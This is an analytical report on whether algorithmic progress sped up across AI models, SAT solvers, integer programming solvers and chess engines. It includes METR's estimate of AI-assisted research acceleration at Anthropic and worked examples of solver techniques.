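In the Rosetta Stone data, every model that set a capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Non-reasoning models don't appear to have sped up in the same way. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model from February 2025, scored 137.2 on the index, 11.4 points above GPT-4 from March 2023. That gain works out to 5.8 points a year, which is slower than the frontier's pace before the break. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had already scored 142.3 in December 2024.

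This comparison is also evidence against a framework release as the cause. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and o1 within three months of each other, so it presumably had much the same software available for both. A better framework should have helped both kinds of model. There is also no obvious candidate near the break. The last major tool listed is torch.compile, from March 2023, 13 months before the estimated date. The interval for the break just reaches back to that month, but a faster compiler mainly saves training time.

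The estimated break comes too early to fit the reasoning explanation well. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, appeared on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated date and about three weeks after the end of its 90% interval.

The shape of the fitted line could account for much of this gap. Epoch AI required the two segments to meet, so the fit cannot include a jump. Suppose the old slope of 8.3 points a year continued until September, when reasoning models brought a one-off gain of 3 points and a new slope of 15.5 points a year. Extended backward, the new line would meet the old one about five months earlier, so the fit could place the break in April.

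The scores of individual models may have contributed too. The frontier rose only from 125.8 to 127.3 in the 13 months between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Gemini 1.5 Pro, another non-reasoning model, then reached 132.3 in May. That score has an uncertainty range of 125 to 134, so it could reflect an early acceleration or noise.

Reasoning was one of several changes in 2024. Epoch AI points out that developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer at around the same time. These changes came too close together for a trend line to separate their effects. Training FLOP also excludes the extra compute used for each answer, so part of the acceleration may not be an improvement in training efficiency.

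### Could the benchmarks have produced the break?

The breaks in different measures would be weaker evidence of a general acceleration if a shared feature of the tests had caused them. The index, the mathematics tests and METR's tasks are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning works especially well on such tasks, and developers have targeted them. The scores could therefore exaggerate how much faster general ability grew.

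The agreement between measures rules out some simpler artefacts. METR measures task length by how long the tasks take humans and doesn't use the Rosetta Stone method to combine scores, so an error in that method couldn't create a break in METR's series. Epoch AI's mathematics index also shows an acceleration, though it uses results on individual questions instead of average benchmark scores. The result also held under four ways of selecting and weighting the models.

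None of these checks addresses the narrow range of tasks. The WeirdML result is a reason to take that limitation seriously, and Epoch AI accepts that progress may not have sped up as much in abilities that are harder to verify. The evidence for faster progress in programming and mathematics is therefore good, but the evidence for a general acceleration is weaker.

### A further acceleration at Anthropic

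AI itself may be the research tool behind the next reported break. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's researchers credited much of the increase to help from AI.

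The figures come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimates:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With models from all developers | 1.4× |

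The choice of analysis affects the estimate at least as much as statistical uncertainty does. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than those of other companies. Taking other evidence into account as well, METR judges that the acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3× to 3×.

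Part of the increase could be a level shift, a one-off jump from the arrival of Claude Mythos, which belongs to a larger family of models than Claude Opus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this possible based on the public models alone, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule out a jump with no change in pace. Including recent internal models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7× to 1.9×.

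A jump combined with a lasting acceleration remains plausible. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's graph and finds that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the points well. The lasting acceleration would then be about 60% instead of 90%.

### How much of it came from AI assistance

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

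The trend line alone can't support such a split, because it looks the same whether the cause is AI assistance, more compute or a new training method. From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff also examined internal data and conducted about 15 interviews. The data covered pre-training, reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. The team also saw figures on staffing, AI use and the compute devoted to each type of training, which are needed to judge the competing explanations.

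Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

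The full evidence didn't settle the cause. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role. The 80% figure is best read as the judgement of well-informed investigators.

Reasoning models are a competing explanation here as well. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the 2024 break was specific to OpenAI's models, which then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration that year, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. This second break might therefore reflect Anthropic gaining the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had gained earlier.

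This would explain why each company appears to have sped up once, and would mean that the two breaks don't show research tools driving progress ever faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a middle position. He accepts that AI labour has contributed a great deal, but thinks some of the speedup came from reinforcement learning allowing the same research effort to produce more progress.

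The cause of an acceleration matters under Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that one of the policy's thresholds requires progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, observed or expected. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic said in a public report in August 2026 that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR calculated from the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97×. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it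 might imminently meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

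## Satisfiability solvers

Researchers can separate the effects of hardware and algorithms on satisfiability solvers by experiment. The field has common test problems, regular competitions since 2002 and many old programs that still run, so anyone can try an old solver on a new computer or a new solver on an old one. MiniSat, a short open-source solver from 2003 that many groups built on, is a close counterpart to a machine learning framework.

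The Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Here is a small example, in which ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and":

(¬a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d) ∧ (d ∨ e)

Each bracket is a clause, and at least one of its terms must be true. Setting d to true and the other variables to false satisfies all four clauses, so the formula is satisfiable. Five variables have only 32 possible combinations of values, but each extra variable doubles that number. The formulas engineers use to check chip designs can have tens of thousands of variables.

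Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). On this formula, the search could run as follows:

1. The solver guesses that d is true, then e, then a.
2. Because a is true, the first two clauses force b and c to be true.
3. The third clause is now false, which is a conflict.
4. The solver traces the conflict back to the guesses behind it, which are a and d.
5. It adds the clause (¬a ∨ ¬d) to the formula, returns to the point just after it guessed d, and sets a to false.

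When older solvers hit a conflict, they backtracked to their latest guess and changed it. They kept no record of what had caused the conflict, so they could run into it again.

### Old solvers on new computers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran three old and three recent solvers on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and a 2019 computer with a 2.6 GHz Xeon. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems each solver solved.

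| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| **Average of the old solvers** | 53 | 80 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **Average of the recent solvers** | 94 | 191 |

A new computer alone adds 27 problems to the average and new solvers alone add 41, but the two together add 138. About half of the total gain appears only when both change. Averaging over the two possible orders of upgrading, as with the Shapley shares for ImageNet, gives algorithms 55% of the credit and hardware 45%.

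Fichte and his co-authors concluded that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. Counting the different problems each group solved gives a tie, with 124 for the three old solvers on the new computer and 124 for the three recent solvers on the old computer. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023), a later article, describes algorithmic progress as dominant, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

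MapleSat19 was the best solver on the new computer but the worst recent solver on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware. So even in this experiment, some of the benefit of newer algorithms depends on newer machines.

The experiment is also flawed because nobody checked the solvers' answers. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) call the experiment "bogus" and point out that Grasp and zChaff both report at least one unsatisfiable problem as satisfiable. They say correcting such errors makes the recent solvers look much better. That would strengthen the conclusion about algorithms, but comparing two periods still can't show when progress sped up.

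### From Chaff to Kissat

Chaff (2001) made the basic steps of the search much faster. A solver has to detect when all but one of a clause's terms are false, because the last term must then be true. Chaff watches only two terms in each clause and checks the clause again only when one of them becomes false. It also introduced a quick rule for choosing which variable to guess next, favouring those from recent conflicts. Chaff was both a faster implementation and a better algorithm, so its release doesn't isolate the effect of either.

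Other groups found Chaff hard to reproduce. Biere (2022) recalls writing a solver called Limmat to understand Chaff from its paper, and says even this simpler program was hard to follow. MiniSat was a response to that problem. The first version had just over 600 lines of code, according to MiniSat's home page, and contained the main techniques of the best solvers of 2003. In *An Extensible SAT-solver*, Eén and Sörensson aimed to explain it well enough for readers to build their own solver very quickly.

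Only 4 of the 19 solvers in the 2002 competition used CDCL, and many early entrants kept their code secret. In a 2023 article, Fichte and colleagues credit MiniSat's success and stricter competition rules with moving the field to open source. Biere and colleagues' histories of the winners show that at least 11 of the 15 yearly winners from 2005 to 2019 used MiniSat or code descended from it. The 2026 competition still uses MiniSat to gauge difficulty. Under the rules in the SAT Competition's *Benchmarks*, at least half of the new problems each team submits should take MiniSat more than a minute.

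Since 2009, many competitions have also had a "hack" track for small changes to an existing solver. One edition, described in the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, limited changes to CaDiCaL to fewer than 1,000 characters. The organisers wanted to isolate the causes of improvements and make it easier for students to enter. The SAT Competition listed no such track for 2025.

Kissat, a leaner successor to CaDiCaL, took over as the common starting point after it won in 2020. Its derivatives won in 2021, 2022 and 2025. The 2026 winner combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that keeps a solver from searching equivalent cases repeatedly, and solved 276 problems, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026). That total can't be compared with those from earlier years because the problem set changes.

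### Whether progress sped up after MiniSat

Running past winners on the same problems avoids this difficulty. Biere and colleagues ran 24 solvers dating from 1992 to 2022 on identical computers, using problems from six competitions held between 2002 and 2022. They found that progress was slow in most years, with a jump every three to five years.

One of the clearest jumps came soon after MiniSat's release. On all six sets of problems, every winner from 2005 onward ranks above every earlier solver. The 2005 competition helps explain the jump. MiniSat entered both alone and combined with SatELite, a program that simplifies the formula before the search begins, and the combination won by a large margin. Both entries used MiniSat, so the margin came from the simplification, not the code base.

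MiniSat may still have helped indirectly. Niklas Eén, one of its two developers, also co-wrote SatELite, and MiniSat was a good solver ready to use with it. But solvers had shared a standard input format since 1993, so a separate simplification program like SatELite could have worked with other solvers too.

The time leap experiment included a 2008 version of MiniSat outside the main comparison, and its results give a rough idea of the pace of solver progress on the 2019 computer.

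| Period | Solvers compared | Problems solved | Yearly rise in the log-odds of solving a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2003 | Grasp to siege | 76 to 93 | 0.05 |
| 2003–2008 | siege to MiniSat | 93 to 178 | 0.45 |
| 2008–2019 | MiniSat to MapleSat19 | 178 to 195 | 0.14 |

Log-odds account for how little room a solver close to the maximum of 200 has to improve. Progress was fastest in the five years after MiniSat's release and then slowed, which looks more like a level shift spread over several years than a lasting trend break. However, each rate depends on just two solvers, and the old solvers gave some wrong answers. The problems came from collections assembled by 2012, so the results may not reflect later gains. Biere and colleagues found another jump in 2016 or 2019, depending on the problems.

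Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, who created Grasp, have argued that the field has had no major performance breakthrough in nearly two decades. Biere and colleagues disagree, but acknowledge that they have an interest in showing progress because they all compete in or organise the competitions. They also cite a study in which the competition winners from 2016 to 2020 were mostly no better than MiniSat at a related optimisation task. The amount of progress therefore depends on what the solvers are used for.

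### The code base and the algorithms it carried

MiniSat is a better test case than Chaff because its first version mostly repackaged known techniques. Its speed advantage over Chaff was uneven. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reproduces a comparison by Marques-Silva in which the 2003 version of MiniSat beat that year's Chaff on six of nine problems. On a seventh, MiniSat took 111 seconds and Chaff took 17, and neither solved the other two. MiniSat also added some improvements, such as shortening the clauses it learned, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cleaner code.

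The larger effect of a readable code base would be on later research. Glucose's developers, for example, added a better way to decide which learned clauses to keep, and could test it without having to write the rest of a solver. The MapleSAT developers then built on Glucose and won every year from 2016 to 2019. A useful research tool should make a chain of small additions like this possible.

But solvers outside the MiniSat family also did well. Biere's PrecoSAT and Lingeling won in 2009, 2013 and 2014, before his Kissat won in 2020. This suggests that an expert could keep up without MiniSat's code, though not without its influence. Ideas also spread between code bases. Rsat's frequent restarts, which helped it win in 2007, became standard in all solvers, so comparing solvers inside and outside the MiniSat family would understate any benefit MiniSat brought to the whole field.

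The hack track comes closest to a controlled experiment because almost all the code is fixed, so a difference in performance must come from the small change. To measure the effect of the code base, researchers would instead need to have similar teams try to add the same idea to MiniSat and to a less readable solver, and record how long each team takes.

### Smooth averages and uneven problems

Grace used the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011 to measure progress more directly. She compared the best solving times for 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions. For random problems, which change with each competition, she compared the times at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each type. The table shows the average yearly reduction in solving time.

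| Problems | 2007–2009 | 2009–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial and handcrafted | 13% | 36% |
| Random, 25th percentile | 6% | 31% |
| Random, 75th percentile | 23% | 45% |

For the industrial and handcrafted problems, this is a rise from about 0.2 to 0.6 doublings of speed a year. It is limited evidence of a trend break because it rests on two intervals, and only 51 of the 189 comparisons come from the later one. In 2011 the organisers also switched to computers with 16 times as much memory, although Grace thinks the hardware explains only part of the difference.

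The timing doesn't point to one cause either. MiniSat was already four years old in 2007. The hack track began in 2009, but PrecoSAT won that year by simplifying the formula during the search as well as before it, and the main idea behind Glucose also appeared in 2009.

Grace found that progress in the six fields she studied was mostly incremental and fairly smooth on a scale of years. Progress on individual SAT problems was much less predictable. Some took almost no time to solve two years later, while a few took two to ten times as long. One problem, from a set Marques-Silva chose to illustrate fast progress, took more than 3,000 seconds in 1998 and 2.9 seconds in 2001. Averages over many problems hide such jumps. Grace's competition data also span only four years, which is too short to show the pattern of jumps that Biere and colleagues found over three decades.

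### Solvers written by AI

AI systems have recently begun to do this research. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code of five solvers from the 2024 competition. One Claude model planned changes and another wrote them. Over 70 rounds, automatic checks rejected faulty versions, and an 800-node cluster timed the rest on the 2024 problems.

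The researchers then tested the modified solvers on the 2025 problems, which the agents had not seen. The three best AI-modified solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 problems. On the same computers, that year's competition winner solved 334, about 4% fewer than the best modified solver, and the runner-up solved 331. The comparison may overstate the AI system's advantage if the researchers picked the three solvers by their 2025 results, since competition entrants have to choose their solvers before they see the problems.

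The agents also depended on earlier human work. Much of the quick early progress came from combining the strengths of the original solvers, and agents that started without human-written rules consistently did worse. Open code and shared test problems had made it easier for people to enter the field, and they now gave the agents a starting point and a clear measure of success.

Other systems change only selected parts of a solver. Sun's AutoSAT used language models to rewrite the rules that guide the search. It beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 problem sets, but Kissat on only 4. Sun, Ye and colleagues report in *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) that a later system, AutoModSAT, improved performance by 40% over its starting solver and by 30% over the best existing ones. *SolSearch* (2025) describes AI-written changes that improved CaDiCaL and Kissat on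 the 2023 competition problems. These are one-off gains over a fixed baseline, so they don't show whether the yearly pace of progress has increased.

In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-discovered algorithm that solves 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability with three terms per clause, in subexponential time. It does not speed up practical solvers, because it amounts to exhaustive search on any formula that fits in a computer's memory, as Szeider (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

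## Integer programming solvers

Integer programming is closely related to satisfiability, but its leading solvers are mostly commercial products with numbered releases. Researchers can therefore run each version of a solver on the same type of computer and date every gain.

A linear program looks for the best value of some quantity under constraints in which everything is proportional. Suppose a workshop earns $50 on a table and $40 on a bench. A table takes 6 hours and 1 sheet of wood, a bench takes 4 hours and 2 sheets, and the workshop has 24 hours and 6 sheets. With x tables and y benches, the problem is to

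maximise 50x + 40y, subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24, x + 2y ≤ 6, and x, y ≥ 0

The best answer is 3 tables and 1.5 benches, which earns $210. A mixed-integer program also requires some or all of the variables to be whole numbers. Rounding down to 3 tables and 1 bench earns $190, but the best whole-number plan is 4 tables and no benches, which earns $200.

Solvers find such answers mainly with three techniques:

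- **Branch and bound** first ignores the whole-number requirement, then splits the problem at a fractional value. Here, the solver would try y ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2 separately. With at least 2 benches the workshop can earn at most $180, so the solver can drop that branch as soon as it has found the $200 plan in the other one.
- **Cutting planes** are extra constraints that exclude fractional answers but no whole-number ones. Adding half of the first constraint to the second gives x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x and y are whole numbers, their sum can't exceed 4. With this constraint added, the linear program gives 4 tables and no benches immediately, and no branching is necessary.
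- **Presolve** simplifies the problem before the search, for example by removing redundant constraints or tightening the limits on a variable. The wood supply alone limits the workshop to 3 benches.

### Bixby's version series

*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes a test that Robert Bixby ran in late 2007 on 12 versions of the solver CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007. He recompiled each version for a bank of identical computers and ran it on 1,892 real-world problems, with a limit of 30,000 seconds (about eight hours) per problem. To compare each version with the next, he divided the old time by the new one for every problem that at least one of the two had solved, then took the geometric mean of these ratios.

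CPLEX 11 performed about as well as the first version of Gurobi, a rival solver from 2009, so Bixby continued the series with Gurobi's upgrades. The table combines figures from his article with those for each Gurobi version in *1000X MIP Tricks* (Bixby, 2012). He published the other eight CPLEX gains only as bars in a chart, so their average here is calculated from the total.

| Upgrade | Speedup |
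|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.2 (1991) to 2.1 | 3.1× |
| CPLEX 2.1 to 3.0 (1994) | Nearly 5.5× |
| CPLEX 6.0 to 6.5 (1998) | More than 10× |
| The other eight CPLEX upgrades | About 1.9× each |
| **All CPLEX upgrades, 1991–2007** | **29,530×** |
| Gurobi 1.0 (2009) to 2.0 | 2.2× |
| Gurobi 2.0 to 3.0 | 2.9× |
| Gurobi 3.0 to 4.0 | 1.3× |
| Gurobi 4.0 to 5.0 (2012) | 1.9× |
| **All Gurobi upgrades, 2009–2012** | **16.2×** |

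Multiplying the two totals gives a speedup of about 475,000 times from software alone. Bixby estimates that faster computers gave a speedup of about 2,000 times over the same period.

Hernandez and Brown replotted the series by release date and found that speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. They call the trend surprisingly consistent and partly attribute its smoothness to averaging over many problems of varying difficulty.

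### The jump at CPLEX 6.5

The largest single gain, a tenfold speedup, came in 1998. It equals 3.3 doublings, or about three and a half years of progress at the pace of one doubling every 13 months. Neither a faster chip nor a better compiler can explain it, because Bixby compiled and ran every version on the same machines.

His explanation is that CPLEX's developers worked through a backlog of unused theory. Ralph Gomory had published a cutting-plane algorithm in the 1950s. In 1983 and 1987, two research teams modified commercial solvers to use cutting planes and presolve, and solved real problems that had seemed intractable. Even so, commercial solvers kept essentially the same integer programming methods from the 1970s until the late 1990s, and got faster only because computers and linear programming improved. For version 6.5, the developers set out to include as many of the neglected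 ideas as they could.

Bixby's breakdown of the gain supports this account. On 78 problems that CPLEX could solve only after the upgrade, he credits cutting planes with a 33-fold speedup, presolve with 7.7-fold, and better choices of branching variable with 2.7-fold. No other change contributed more than 1.3-fold. These problems are among those that gained most, so the factors are much larger than on a typical problem. But not all theory was useful in practice. The ellipsoid method of 1979 was the first to guarantee that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), nobody has made it perform well on a computer.

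A tool may still have helped indirectly. Older solvers were closed systems, and two researchers working on the travelling salesman problem in the 1980s complained that theirs made it hard to add constraints during a run. CPLEX, released in 1988, came as a library that other programs could call, which made such research easier. If this library contributed to the jump, the effect took ten years to appear in the commercial product, far longer than the lag analysts would normally allow. Bixby also blames the success of the 1970s solvers for stagnation in the field, so a dominant tool can hold back progress.

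The jump stands out in Bixby's chart, which has one bar for each upgrade, because the bar for 6.5 is about twice as tall as the next tallest. Grace warns that this chart isn't to scale in time, because the developers released versions at uneven intervals. In the plot by date, the same jump is one step in a climb of almost 19 doublings. If the trend line passes through the middle of the step, the points on either side are only about 1.7 doublings away from it, which is easy to overlook on an axis that long.

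The jump also makes the trend steeper. If the releases were spread evenly over the 21 years, a step of 3.3 doublings in year 7 would add 0.21 doublings a year to the slope of a fitted straight line. A doubling time of 13 months is 0.92 doublings a year, so almost a quarter of that apparently steady pace could come from one release.

A backlog can be used up only once, so the gain should be a level shift. Earlier studies of CPLEX give some support for this. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold et al., 2022) cites one that found a 12-fold speedup between the versions of 1997 and 2002, and a follow-up that found a further 4.7-fold speedup by 2012. Those figures imply a doubling every 17 months in the period with the jump and every 54 months afterwards. Gurobi's figures are evidence against a level shift, with a doubling about every nine months between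 2009 and 2012. The test problems and time limits also differed, so whether the underlying pace changed after 1998 remains unclear.

### How the method affects the estimate

The total of 29,530 depends heavily on how Bixby combined the results. Andrea Lodi compared CPLEX 1.2 directly with CPLEX 11.0 on 1,734 problems and found a mean speedup of only 67.9. Over 16 years, that is a doubling every 32 months, instead of the 13 months that Bixby's total implies.

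Much of the gap probably comes from problems that the early versions couldn't finish. In a related test with the same 30,000-second limit, CPLEX 1.2 solved 15% of the problems and CPLEX 11.0 solved 67%. Here is a simplified case with three versions and two problems:

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 1,000 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Hard problem | Unsolved at 30,000 s | Unsolved at 30,000 s | 300 s |

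Comparing A directly with C gives a speedup of 100 on both problems. Bixby's method first compares A with B on the easy problem alone, because neither version solved the hard one, and gives a speedup of 100. It then compares B with C on both problems, where the speedups are 1 and 100, with a geometric mean of 10. Multiplying the two results gives a total speedup of 1,000.

Either answer could be closer to the truth. The direct comparison assumes that version A would have solved the hard problem just after the time limit, which almost certainly overstates A's speed. Bixby's method in effect assumes that the upgrade from A to B helped the hard problem as much as the easy one. Lodi's 67.9 is therefore best read as a low estimate and 29,530 as a projection, as Bixby calls it.

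The large speedup in this series comes from averaging ratios. Hernandez and Brown incorrectly describe the series as based on the total time spent on all the problems. If CPLEX 11.0 failed on a third of the problems, it spent the full 30,000 seconds on each of those, so the total time could have fallen at most about threefold since 1991.

Hernandez and Brown also point out that Bixby was head of Gurobi and had an incentive to show large gains. His choice of problems and methods could have favoured large gains even if every measurement was correct. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, gives 12.8 instead of 16.2 for the same four Gurobi upgrades, and extends the overall total to more than 1.1 million. The difference between 12.8 and 16.2 is only a third of a doubling, much less than the difference between his method and Lodi's.

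Developers can also tune a solver to the problems they test it on. *MIPLIB 2010* (Koch, Achterberg and colleagues, 2010), a paper on the field's standard problem library, adds that practitioners tend to work with models they can already solve, so solvers improve most on those.

### Solvers of 2001 and 2020

Koch and colleagues ran a newer comparison on a modern desktop computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest result from a group of solvers released around 2001 with the fastest from a group released by 2020. This measures the best available software, so the result doesn't depend on any single company's product. But one of the four researchers worked for FICO, which sells one of the solvers.

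| Source of the gain | Linear programs | Mixed-integer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 9× | 50× |
| Hardware | 20× | 20× |
| Both | 180× | 1,000× |

Koch and colleagues estimated the hardware gain by running old software on both an 870 MHz Pentium III from around 2001 and the newer computer. They couldn't also test new solvers on old hardware, as the time leap challenge did for satisfiability, because the new solvers don't run on the Pentium III.

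Koch and colleagues also ran a small test of the effect of newer compilers. One part of CPLEX, which solves a special type of network problem, had apparently not changed between the 2000 and 2019 versions, but the later version was built with a newer compiler. On the same computer, the two versions ran at almost the same speed, with average times of 55.6 and 55.8 seconds reported in slides on the study. Two decades of compiler improvements therefore made almost no difference to this code, although other parts of a solver may have benefited more.

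The 50-fold gain comes partly from hardware. The new solvers could use up to eight processor cores, while the old mixed-integer solvers could use only one. Developers had to redesign their algorithms to use the extra cores, so they deserve some of the credit, but the gain would not exist on a single-core chip.

A 50-fold gain over about 20 years is a doubling about every three and a half years, much slower than in Bixby's series. The periods and methods differ, so the comparison doesn't show that progress slowed.

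The evidence of a slowdown is stronger for linear programming. Bixby reports a 3,300-fold algorithmic speedup between 1988 and 2004, after a 1984 paper on interior-point methods had revived a field that many considered finished. He found almost no improvement in the standard algorithms after 2004. This looks like a downward trend break, and it happened while computers and compilers kept improving.

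### What the averages leave out

The 50-fold figure covers only the 105 of 339 problems that both groups of solvers could finish within 24 hours. In the 2017 version of the standard library, no old solver could finish 149 of the 240 problems within 24 hours on the modern computer. On those 149, the new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds and finished 123 in under ten minutes.

No single speedup can describe this change, because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed. Analysts often enter the time limit as the solving time of an unsolved problem, sometimes multiplied by a penalty. Koch and colleagues show how much the result then depends on these choices:

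| Time limit | No penalty | Limit counted 10 times | Limit counted 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

All six numbers compare the same software on the same problems. An analyst who changed the time limit partway through a series could create a large false break.

Extra computing power did little to make more problems solvable. Running the old solvers for 24 hours instead of 2 solved only 14 more problems. Better algorithms often reduce the number of branches a solver has to explore. On one problem, an old solver on the Pentium III explored 28,354 branches in 32 hours, while a new solver on the modern computer needed one branch and 2.7 seconds.

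Individual ideas also tend to speed up a few problems greatly and the rest hardly at all. Gurobi's developers found that branches sometimes overlap, so the solver searches the same possibilities twice. Removing the overlap affected 35 of their 510 test problems. The median gain on those was about 1%, but the solving time for one problem fell from more than 10,000 seconds to 0.01. A small test set could show a jump or no progress, depending on whether it included that problem.

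### Solvers on GPUs

As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs. GPUs are best at dense blocks of arithmetic, but the tables of numbers in an integer program are almost entirely zeros. Standard methods also repeatedly solve large systems of equations, work that is hard to divide among a GPU's thousands of small processors.

PDLP, which Google researchers published in 2021, avoids those systems. It is a first-order method, which improves an approximate answer through many steps that take little computation. Each step mainly multiplies the problem's matrix by a list of numbers, which GPUs can do quickly even when most of the matrix's entries are zero. cuPDLP is a GPU version of PDLP, and NVIDIA's cuOpt library also includes one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites the growing use of GPUs for linear programs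 as a reason solvers are still improving.

PDLP is the nearest equivalent in integer programming to the arrival of CUDA in machine learning. It should matter most for very large linear programs, and its direct effect on mixed-integer problems is likely to be smaller. Bixby estimated that difficult linear programs block only about 2% of real-world mixed-integer problems. Branch and bound also solves thousands of slightly different linear programs in a row. The simplex method can start each one from the previous solution, but it needs that solution as a basis, a form PDLP doesn't produce directly.

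In one of Bixby's examples, an airline-style scheduling problem with 157,323 constraints took 18 hours to solve as a linear program, before any branching. After 92 days, the solver had still not proved that its best schedule was within 3% of the optimum. A GPU method that solved the initial linear program instantly but sped up nothing else would have saved less than 1% of that time.

Bixby's way of measuring progress would also work poorly for GPU solvers. The new software would gain nothing from its main advance on a computer without a GPU, while on a computer with one, the old versions would not use the most powerful chip, so the measured algorithmic progress would include a hardware gain.

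If solver progress sped up after 2020, stronger competition would be as plausible a cause as GPUs. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* reports that several companies entered the market around that time, including Cardinal Operations with COPT in 2019, Alibaba with MindOpt in 2020 and Huawei with OptVerse in 2021. Some of these solvers soon ranked among the best in public benchmarks.

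## Chess engines

Chess has the closest match to a pure research-tool release. In early 2013 the developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, adopted Fishtest, a system that tests proposed changes on volunteers' computers. Fishtest only lets developers find out sooner whether an idea works, and does not itself make the engine run faster.

### Ratings on fixed hardware

The Elo system rates players so that the gap between two ratings predicts their results. If one engine's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

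expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

To measure software progress, testers play an old version of an engine against a new one on the same computer with the same thinking time, then convert the score into a rating difference. A lead of 100 points implies a score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points implies 91%.

The measured gap between two engines depends on the opponents they play. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares Stockfish 3 (2013) with Stockfish 13 (2021). The gap is 631 points when the developers play Stockfish versions against each other, but 379 points on an independent list that includes many engines. Very large gaps are hard to measure. In the same experiments, a recent Stockfish won all 1,000 games against Rebel 6, a 1990s engine, which shows that Rebel is weaker but not by how much.

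Faster hardware also raises an engine's rating, so analysts can convert a rating gain into an equivalent reduction in compute. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) counts about 99 rating points as one doubling of efficiency. By this measure, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year, doubling every 19 months.

### The shares of hardware and software

In a 2022 analysis, Tom Adamczewski separated hardware gains from software gains in chess engines by measuring how much engines improved at a fixed clock speed (processor cycles per second). According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he found hardware roughly twice as important as software, which puts software's share of the improvement at about a third. Newer processors also do more work per cycle, so if he adjusted only for clock speed, software's share includes some hardware gains.

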